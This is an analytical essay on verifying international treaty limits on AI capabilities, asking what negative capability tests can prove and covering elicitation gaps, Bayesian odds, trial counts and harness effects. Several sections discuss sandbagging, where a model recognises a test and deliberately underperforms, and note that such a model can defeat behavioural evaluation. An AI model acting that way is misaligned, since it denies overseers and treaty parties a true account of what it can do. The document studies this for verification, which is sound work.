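# Treaty limits on AI capabilities when tests can show presence but not absence: safety margins and the burden of proof

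## What a chemical assay settles and a capability test does not

A treaty limit on AI capabilities is an international agreement not to build or keep AI models that can do certain dangerous things, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or breaking into defended computer networks without human help. Such treaties exist so far only as proposals. A ban is of little use to a state that cannot find out whether the others keep it, so most of the writing on the subject concerns verification, the means of detecting a breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such means for detecting two physical breaches: a data centre larger than the agreement allows, and a training run that breaks its limits, for example by using too much computation. A ban on what a model can do is harder to check because somebody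 has to test the model. If the dangerous behaviour does not appear, either the model lacks the ability or the testers lacked the skill to bring it out.

Chemical weapons are the natural comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic agents that a laboratory can look for in a sample of soil or water. An AI test settles whether a system has a capability only when the result is positive. Laboratory analysis doesn't always settle whether a banned agent is present either, and understanding why shows what an AI treaty would have to do without.

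### How a laboratory tests for a listed agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, and Schedule 1 contains the warfare agents themselves. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), representatives of the inspected state take the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the state may keep a portion or a duplicate. If the sample goes abroad for analysis, at least two laboratories must examine it. An OPCW leaflet by Emily Dearing Crampton Flood describes the usual division into eight portions, with one for the inspected state, two for on-site analysis, and five in reserve for outside laboratories. A state that disputes the finding therefore has material to repeat the analysis.

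The main instrument is the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. It separates a mixture into its components, which emerge at different times, then breaks each component into fragments and records their masses. The time and the pattern of masses depend on the molecule, and they are the same in any laboratory that uses the same conditions. Analysts compare the pattern with a database (the OPCW's has data on over 5,000 compounds) and then with a reference chemical, a pure specimen of the suspected substance. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) require consistent results from at least two different techniques.

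That requirement has a practical reason. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) describe in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* how their laboratory at Lawrence Livermore in California nearly misidentified a compound in an OPCW test. The software matched the unknown to 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone with a probability of 85%. When the team made that compound and ran it through the same instrument, it emerged at a different time and produced a different pattern. Further techniques pointed to 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide, which has the same atoms arranged in a ring and forms when mustard agent breaks down. The team made this compound too, and it matched. The database entry had been wrong. Comparing an unknown with a reference sample is chemists' settled procedure for catching such mistakes.

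A known detection limit comes next. The standard definition, in IUPAC's *limit of detection* (IUPAC is the international union of chemists), starts from blanks, which are samples known to contain none of the substance. The smallest reading that counts as a detection is

L = m + k × s

where m is the average reading on the blanks, s is their standard deviation, and k is a number that the laboratory chooses according to how sure it wants to be. With k = 3 and noise that follows the normal curve, a blank will cross the line about once in 740 measurements. A substance whose true signal sits exactly on the line will still read below it half the time, so a careful laboratory promises detection only somewhat above L. For the OPCW's main instrument the limit usually lies at the level of parts per million. Test samples of blood or urine can be harder: Craig Brinkworth, who leads an Australian verification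 team, speaks of concentrations as low as 4 parts per billion in Australian Defence Magazine's *DST seeks greater role in enforcing chemical weapons ban*.

The OPCW measures the laboratories' error rate by sending them samples to which another laboratory has added known chemicals, without telling them which ones. In the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven chemicals with sufficient supporting data (OPCW, 2026). Ten of the other thirteen also reported all seven, but the evaluators found some of their data insufficient. None received the F given for a false positive. Laboratories from the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom all scored seven out of seven, so governments that disagree on much else have reason to accept one another's chemical analyses. Results were worse a year earlier, when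 only 7 of 24 regular participants found all eight chemicals and 16 of the 23 that reported on time missed the same one (OPCW, 2025).

The scoring rules also reflect a judgement that a false accusation between states does more harm than a missed chemical. Under the 1997 criteria, a laboratory loses one point for missing a chemical but fails outright for a single false positive.

### What a negative assay covers

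According to the OPCW leaflet, the purpose of all this is to prove "the presence or absence of a particular scheduled chemical in a sample". The result applies only to the sample, not to the whole site. OPCW (2026) gives an example from Syria, where inspectors visited eight undeclared locations and collected 15 samples from three of them. At one of those three, a single sample had tested positive in August 2025, and the team went back in January 2026 for four more to clarify the finding. If the August sample had come from clean ground a few metres away, a competent laboratory might have reported nothing.

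The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) warns that traces of an agent can stick to the container walls during long storage, so a second analysis may miss what the first detected. Koester and colleagues also note that no single technique detects every chemical relevant to the Convention.

A negative assay supports the claim that a sample contained less than a stated concentration of a substance when the laboratory analysed it. It does not show that the rest of the site, or the country, is free of the substance. But it does give a numerical upper bound for that sample, and treaty parties can negotiate the bound and the number of samples to take. Other laboratories can also repeat the assay. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, laboratories designated by the OPCW (2018) confirmed the United Kingdom's identification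 of the chemical using samples that the OPCW's own team had collected.

### How evaluators test a model for a hazardous capability

A chemical assay looks for a molecule, but a test of an AI model relies on tasks that stand in for the harm evaluators fear, such as finding and exploiting flaws in programs known to be vulnerable. Evaluators write instructions and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run code, read the outcome and try again. They then run the tasks and score the results. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than lack of skill. Good evaluators therefore also seek a version without that training, or train the refusals away.

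A *capability* is what a model can be made to do with some feasible combination of prompting, tools and further training, whether or not anyone has yet made it do so. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a model showed in a test and the performance better methods could draw out. The *banned threshold* is the level of capability a treaty prohibits.

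Developers already accept that testing a model includes trying to draw out its capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, quotes one company's promise to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessors gave the company half marks on this point because it offered no evidence that its effort would match that of people who might misuse the model. A chemist would check a test method by adding a known amount of the substance to a clean sample and seeing whether the method detected it. Evaluators seldom have the equivalent, a model known to have the dangerous capability at a known strength.

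The computation used to train an AI model can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs, and an agreement could forbid training runs above a given number of them. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. But the count measures what went into a model, and two models with the same count can differ a good deal in what they can do.

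### Some method and every method

The difficulty with a negative result is logical. A method is one particular combination of prompts, tools and extra training, and a model's capability C is the highest score that any feasible method gets from it. The model breaks the treaty if C is at least T, the banned threshold. Evaluators try several methods and record the best score, B. Leaving luck in scoring aside, B can never exceed C, and the difference C − B is the elicitation gap.

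If B reaches T, so does C, because "the model can do X" means that some feasible method gets X out of it, and the evaluators have found one. If B falls short of T, C may be on either side of T, because "the model cannot do X" is a claim about every feasible method, and the evaluators have tried only a few. A hundred more failed attempts would not prove that claim, since the list of methods has no end and some have yet to be invented. A technique published next year may get X out of a model that has not changed since its test. A capability test therefore puts no upper limit on C, whereas a chemical assay can limit how much of a substance a sample contains. Better instruments may later find traces of sarin in an old sample below the old detection limit, but the earlier statement that the sample contained less than that limit remains true.

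If "feasible" allowed unlimited further training, almost any model could be trained to do X, and the ban would cover nearly everything. A workable treaty has to cap the extra training it counts, perhaps as a fraction of the FLOP used in the original run. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require explicit training. The paper also defines a capability as average performance that stays significantly above a baseline over a range of questions and prompts. That definition suits research into how models work but not a ban, because a model that fails with 99 prompts and reliably succeeds with the hundredth has a low average but is still dangerous.

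One success proves that the model can do the task it did, but that task may not amount to the banned capability. If the solution was in the training data, the model may only have remembered it. Evaluators can deal with this by using new problems and repeating the run, but they have no comparable remedy when a model fails.

### Barnett and Thiergart on lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, apply this asymmetry to AI governance. They hold that a successful test "conclusively establishes" a capability and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do. They say tests give no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out the best a model can do. In their main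 example, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded on a set of security problems 5% of the time and then, with new scaffolding and no change to the model, 71% of the time at the first attempt. They add that tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will do, or rule out dangers nobody has thought to test for.

They also claim that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of its absence. Logic alone does not support this claim. A negative result cannot prove absence, but how much it should lower one's confidence that the capability exists depends on how often such a test finds a capability that is there, which has to be measured.

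Barnett and Thiergart accept that some negative results are useful. When the worry is misuse by people, testers need only be better at drawing out the model's capabilities than the people they fear, so they have to rule out only the methods within those people's reach. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, particularly if the testers may retrain the model and the amateurs cannot. This helps less in a treaty, where the suspected party is a state that holds the model and may keep working on it for years after the inspectors have left.

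It also does not help when a model underperforms on purpose, known as *sandbagging*. Unlike a soil sample, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its answers. Barnett and Thiergart write that further training can overcome this where people have good examples to train on, but not for skills that go beyond what humans know.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, because a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. The proof concerns an idealised model, and how closely present systems resemble it is an open empirical question. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the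 elicitation used. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, together with the conditions under which they obtained them.

None of this entitles an accuser to assume that a model has a hidden capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might cause catastrophe, observes that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that such a capability exists. If a state's model has passed every test, nobody has shown either a breach or compliance, so the state and its rival can each fairly say that the other has not proved its case.

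### What follows from a negative result

Four treaty designs differ on what follows legally when a test for a banned capability finds nothing, and a treaty has to choose between them before the case arises.

- **Elicitation standard:** the parties agree before any testing on the protocol, with its effort, access and decision rule, and a model that passes counts as compliant.
- **Safety margin:** the treaty's restrictions begin at an *action line* some distance below the banned threshold, so that a model which tests have underrated may still be under the threshold itself.
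- **Presumption of capability:** once an easily checked fact is established, such as training compute above a set number of FLOP, the treaty treats the model as having the capability unless the state produces evidence good enough to set the presumption aside.
- **Burden of proof on the declaring state:** the party that reports a model must itself show, to an agreed standard, that the capability is absent, and it loses if the question stays unresolved.

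## How much a failed test lowers the odds that a capability exists

A failed test can be evidence that a capability is absent, even though Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests put no upper bound on what a model can do. Similarly, a clear X-ray lowers the probability of a fracture without ruling one out, and how much it lowers it depends on the share of fractures that X-rays catch. For a capability test, the equivalent figure is its *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects a capability that is present.

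### Bayes' rule applied to a negative result

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models, or 30%, have a banned capability. This share is an illustration, not an estimate. A test with a sensitivity of 80% detects 240 of the 300 and misses 60. If the test never gives a false alarm, the other 700 models also test negative, so 60 of the 760 negative results, or 7.9%, belong to models that have the capability. If the sensitivity is only 30%, the test misses 210 models, and 23% of the 910 negative results belong to models that have the capability.

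The general rule works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Here s is the sensitivity and f is the probability of a false alarm. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio* of the negative result. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no information, and a ratio closer to 0 means stronger evidence of absence. The test with 80% sensitivity has a ratio of 0.2, and the one with 30% has a ratio of 0.7. False alarms have little effect on this calculation. If f were 10% instead of zero, the 7.9% would become 8.7%.

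So tests cannot prove that a capability is absent, but they can give good reason to believe it is. Barnett and Thiergart make the weaker claim that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of absence on its own, which is correct for the 30% test but wrong for the 80% test.

A second test helps only if it catches models the first one missed. If it also has 80% sensitivity and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, it catches 48 of the 60 capable models the first one missed. That leaves 12 capable models among the 712 in which neither test found the capability, or 1.7%. If the second test misses the same 60, the probability stays at 7.9%. Real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. A second test that catches 40% of what the first one missed would lower the probability to 4.9%.

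Rival states will not start from the same 30% estimate. Suppose one government puts the chance of a hidden capability at 60% and another puts it at 5%. If both apply the rule correctly after the same negative result from the 80% test, the first will lower its estimate to 23% and the second to 1%. An agreed test can therefore settle how much a negative result should lower everyone's odds, but not what the final odds should be. How low those odds need to be depends on how much harm a missed breach would do compared with a needless restriction.

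### Sampling error and elicitation error

A test can miss a capability through *sampling error*, when its method works some of the time but the testers happen to see only failures, or through *elicitation error*, when the method could not bring out the capability no matter how many times they tried.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how large sampling error can be. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, testers who ran only three attempts would have had a 0.7³, or 34%, chance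 of seeing them all fail and reporting that the model could not do it. With ten attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

The 30% is itself uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, ten attempts would all fail about half the time.

Rarer successes take many more attempts to see. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The experiment measured lapses in refusal rather than skill, but the same arithmetic applies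 to a hazardous skill that appears once in several thousand attempts.

Repeating a test does not reduce elicitation error. AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. According to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time under this limit on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A hundred more attempts under the limit would only have measured its success rate under the limit more precisely. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that budget.

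The two errors can go into one formula. Let e be the probability that the testers' method is able to bring out the capability, given that the model has it, and let p be the success rate per attempt when the method does work. Then n attempts have a sensitivity of

s = e × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the capability exists. If it does, suppose the test method has a 70% chance of being able to elicit it (e), and that each attempt with a method that can do so has a 30% chance of success (p). Three failed attempts lower the chance that the capability exists to 19%, ten lower it to 12%, and an unlimited number would lower it to 11.4%. After about ten attempts, testers should spend their money on a different method, because almost all the remaining doubt is about whether this one can elicit the capability at all. They can estimate e only through experiments on elicitation.

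### How many clean trials a claim of absence needs

A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts can technically do the task, but no one would want a treaty to ban it for that. The treaty's threshold therefore needs to include a success rate, which makes a claim of absence an ordinary statistical question. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats it as a one-sided test. The testers choose a rate p₀, run n independent trials and count the successes. They may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if so few successes would be unlikely at a true rate of p₀ or above.

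If a model's true success rate on a task is p₀, all n trials fail with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. To rule out a success rate of 10% or more with a 5% risk of error, testers therefore need 29 trials without a success. At the same risk of error, ten failed trials rule out only rates above 26%, and five rule out only rates above 45%. AISI averages recent models' scores on its shorter exercises over five runs.

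The test can also fail to clear a model that is below the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a model with a true success rate of 2% will still succeed at least once in 29 trials 44% of the time, and so fail a test that permits no successes. If the testers instead run 46 trials and permit one success, the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold stays at 5%, and the 2% model passes 77% of the time. This 77% is the test's *power* for that model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the power to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

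In a sequential test, the testers update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop as soon as it is decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, which matters if each trial is a long simulated attack. Testing several capabilities requires more trials for each one, because every additional test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance among the tests, so a treaty that banned five capabilities would need 44 clean trials for each instead of 29.

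### What a clean sheet is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean sheet, a set of trials without a single harmful output, should move somebody's odds. (Red-teaming is testing in which people play the attacker.) Kaur compares a model that produces harmful outputs at a rate p with an acceptable one whose rate is a fraction r of that, usually half. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

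Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]ⁿ

The table applies this to 520 clean prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test set) and a starting probability of 30% that the model is the dangerous one. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for a model with the dangerous rate to have less than a 5% chance of giving only clean results.

| Rate p of the dangerous model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | What 30% becomes | Prompts needed |
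|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 25% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 29% | 29,956 |

If a capability shows up on 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. At 0.01%, finding no instances on AdvBench is almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

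The result also depends on what the dangerous model is compared with. After 299 clean prompts at p = 1%, a 30% starting probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 2% if the only alternative is a model that never produces the output, but only to about 9% if the alternative is a model with half the dangerous rate. Distinguishing a model just above a line from one just below it takes far more testing than distinguishing a capable model from one that lacks the capability.

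Since testers can run only so many trials, there is a rate below which no clean sheet will do. If N is the largest feasible number of trials and τ the factor by which the result must shrink the odds, the boundary is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 trials and r at one half, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000 if a failed test only has to halve the odds that the capability exists. Kaur argues that below p_min, developers should stop building larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons capability falls below p_min, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. Whether such a rare success would matter to a treaty depends on the capability. An attacker who can try a break-in a million times and see at once which attempt worked can use a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, but someone following instructions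 for making a pathogen can't check 100,000 versions.

Kaur also finds that if a dangerous model would produce harmful outputs above a certain rate (0.13% for 520 prompts), a test with no harmful outputs is more informative than a test with exactly one. This is of limited use for a treaty because the comparison concerns rates. At a rate of 1%, the dangerous model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single one counts in the tested model's favour. But where a treaty bans being able to do something at all, one reproduced success is enough to show a violation.

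As Kaur says, the mathematics is old, and the case of zero events in n trials goes back to a 1983 medical paper. The harm rates are assumptions.

### Finding rare successes with fewer trials

Kaur says the boundary would move if directed testing of rare events were shown to need fewer trials than the usual number, which grows in proportion to 1/p. Several recent methods push in that direction. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs. They sample from that version and weight each output by its probability under the original model relative to the unsafe one. Their estimates match those of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. A saving of that size would lower Kaur's boundary without removing it. Liu, Didier and colleagues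 (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, get their gains from the original model alone, by directing more samples to partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

The weighting can also fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how, when the unsafe version seldom produces the particular harmful outputs that the original would produce, a few samples receive very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses.

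In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test prompt draws out the behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to project how the highest will grow as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse cases. The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts, and they note that adversaries may adapt.

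All of this work reduces sampling error, but elicitation error remains. In Angell and colleagues' own data, rewording a request without any attempt to trick the model could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

### Why a high success rate is not enough

Testers often report an attack method's success rate, the share of attempts in which it gets harmful output. Kaur shows that this rate alone does not determine how much a failed attempt should lower the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose that a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. One failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and lowers a 30% starting probability that the model is dangerous to 4.5%. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would take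 about 4,400 prompts. If the team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of harmless ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the probability falls only from 30% to 22%. If both figures are 90%, a failure does not change the probability. Kaur chose these percentages to show how the formula behaves and did not measure them.

A test that harmless models often pass can still be good at ruling a capability out. The LessWrong essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* criticizes current tests for working in only one direction, since a model that fails is probably safe but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Bayes' rule predicts this for an easy test. If 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.4, which lowers a 30% probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%. Under a treaty, such a test can clear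 weak models with little effort. But the essay notes that newer models pass the older easy tests, so those tests can't clear them.

### Sensitivity near the threshold

So far each test has had a single sensitivity, but a test suite may be good at detecting moderate danger and poor at detecting extreme danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and describe a set of tests by a detection rate r(y) for each level y. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If the model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

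exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests that fall between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal that the model has crossed the threshold, so adding tests below the threshold does not make detection more likely.

If the threshold is at 5 and the detection rate is a constant 0.5 per level up to 10, the probability that testing misses the crossing is about 8%. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has the money to build harder tests, the probability rises to about 41%, which is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)). If the threshold is also 8 or higher, it exceeds 80%.

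The model also implies that a state is hard to catch if its AI is only slightly over the threshold. At a detection rate of 0.5, the tests would miss an AI model 0.2 units over the threshold 90% of the time, and they would reach 80% sensitivity only for AI models 3.2 units over it. A claim of 80% sensitivity is therefore incomplete without the distance above the threshold at which it applies.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They assume that danger can be placed on one scale and that tests never give false positives, and they acknowledge that measuring real detection rates would be difficult.

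### The argument premise by premise

The case for treating a negative result as evidence of absence rests on five premises:

1. The test comes out positive more often for models that have the capability than for models that lack it.
2. The testers know how much more often, for models of the kind in question and at a stated distance past the threshold.
3. When a capability is present, one test's failure to detect it does not make the next test's failure more likely.
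4. The model performs in the test as well as it would outside it.
5. The model under test, and the methods available for using it, are the ones that matter to the treaty.

If all five hold, each negative result multiplies the odds that the capability exists by the result's likelihood ratio, and enough tests can make those odds as small as anyone likes.

Trials are often not independent. Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench count as about 153 independent trials. As a rough approximation, the chance that a model with a 1% harm rate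 produces no harmful responses rises from 0.5% to about 21%. Attempts by human experts are also correlated when each builds on the last. A specialist who makes a hundred such attempts has run one trial, and a second trial would require another person to start without the first one's notes. Two national institutes that use the same software and published techniques would also tend to miss the same things, even if neither had seen the other's results.

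A model that recognises a test and underperforms undermines both independence and the fourth premise. Every negative result then has the same cause, and Kaur argues that this limits how much information the tests can provide, however many are run. *What Lies Beyond Perception* adds that trying harder with the same evaluator does not help against such a model, though a different evaluator may.

The fifth premise can fail without any mistake by the testers. In the April tests, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems, since it had got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, AISI reported that a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A negative result applies only to the checkpoint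 tested, so a treaty would have to specify how much further training makes the result out of date.

To measure a test's sensitivity, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability, and they must record how often the test detects the capability in that model. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a failed test had a sensitivity of 80% or 30%. If the inspected model tries to hide its ability and the reference model doesn't, the published rate will be too high for the inspected model.

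## How far tests have fallen short of what models could do

Nobody can measure the whole elicitation gap, the difference between what tests show and what a model can do, because the best possible method for drawing out a model's abilities is unknown. Researchers can only estimate a minimum by testing the same model with a weaker method and then a stronger one. Such comparisons point to three causes, and each needs a different response in a treaty. Testers may spend too little effort or use the wrong tools, and a treaty can require them to do better. A better method may not have been invented yet, which no testing rule can fix, so the treaty has to allow for later discoveries. Or the model may perform below its ability, and then inspectors may need the right to retrain it.

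### Too little effort or the wrong tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's scores with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

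Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at equal effort and lists the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) | 39.1 |
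| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) | 61.5 |

The weaker harness cost more at every setting, so a test's price is a poor guide to how thorough it was. ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness lets it compare companies under the same conditions. A treaty should go by the higher score, because the model reached it with a feasible method.

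A similar shortfall came to light after outside users already had the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff examined the model's attempts and found two faults in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. Correcting both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI could diagnose the problem because it knew how it had trained its models to use their memory. An inspector with a neutral harness may lack that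 knowledge, and the people who have it work for the party under inspection.

Testers can also stop too early. The previous section described a hacking task that GPT-5.5 failed under a limit of 2.5 million tokens and solved without it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect across many tasks. AISI estimates each model's *time horizon* in hacking, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with an 80% success rate. The leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

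A fixed token budget is most likely to be too small for the hardest tasks. AISI found that the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a human, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a low limit understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

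More tokens do not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. Once the score has levelled off, testers have reason to believe that more tokens would not help, though a different tool still might.

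The effect of scaffolding varies even more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* reports a much smaller difference for the later Claude 4 Opus, which reached 67% with a minimal scaffold and 74% with a better one. This smaller difference may not mean that better models need less help, since *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used.

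A good scaffold can improve results more than switching to a better model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that AI models had built for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4. Every scaffold raised the small model's accuracy well above its unaided score, and many raised it above that of GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. A scaffold that drew on human ideas did better still.

It is not always clear that such gains come from the model. *Restricting the Model* describes a system for finding software flaws, built around a very small model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The full system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted, but most of its success came from hand-written parts, including a search for known patterns and a collection of ready-made exploits. Without those parts, the same model found no flaws that a program crash could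 confirm, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

This is a problem for defining capability as the best result of any feasible method. If the method can include tools that do nearly all the work, a ban on finding software flaws would cover tiny models that contribute very little. A treaty therefore has to limit the tools it counts, just as it has to limit the amount of further training it counts (see the first section).

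### Methods that come after the test

*Post-training enhancements* are improvements to a finished model, such as new tools, better prompts and further training on selected examples. One way to compare them is by their *compute-equivalent gain*, which *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines as the multiplier on training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a new way of prompting makes a model as good as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

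The early estimates are large. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues for improvements from specialised data that matched a thousandfold increase in training compute. AISI has estimated that elicitation techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

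A treaty should not use either number without adjustment. The Davidson figure dates from 2023, before reasoning models changed how much a finished model could gain from thinking longer. A gain on the tasks in a specialised data set may not carry over to other tasks, and an average over many techniques is a poor guide to the gain from the best technique for a particular weapon. Eli and Joel warn that their own forecast of future gains contains a lot of guesswork.

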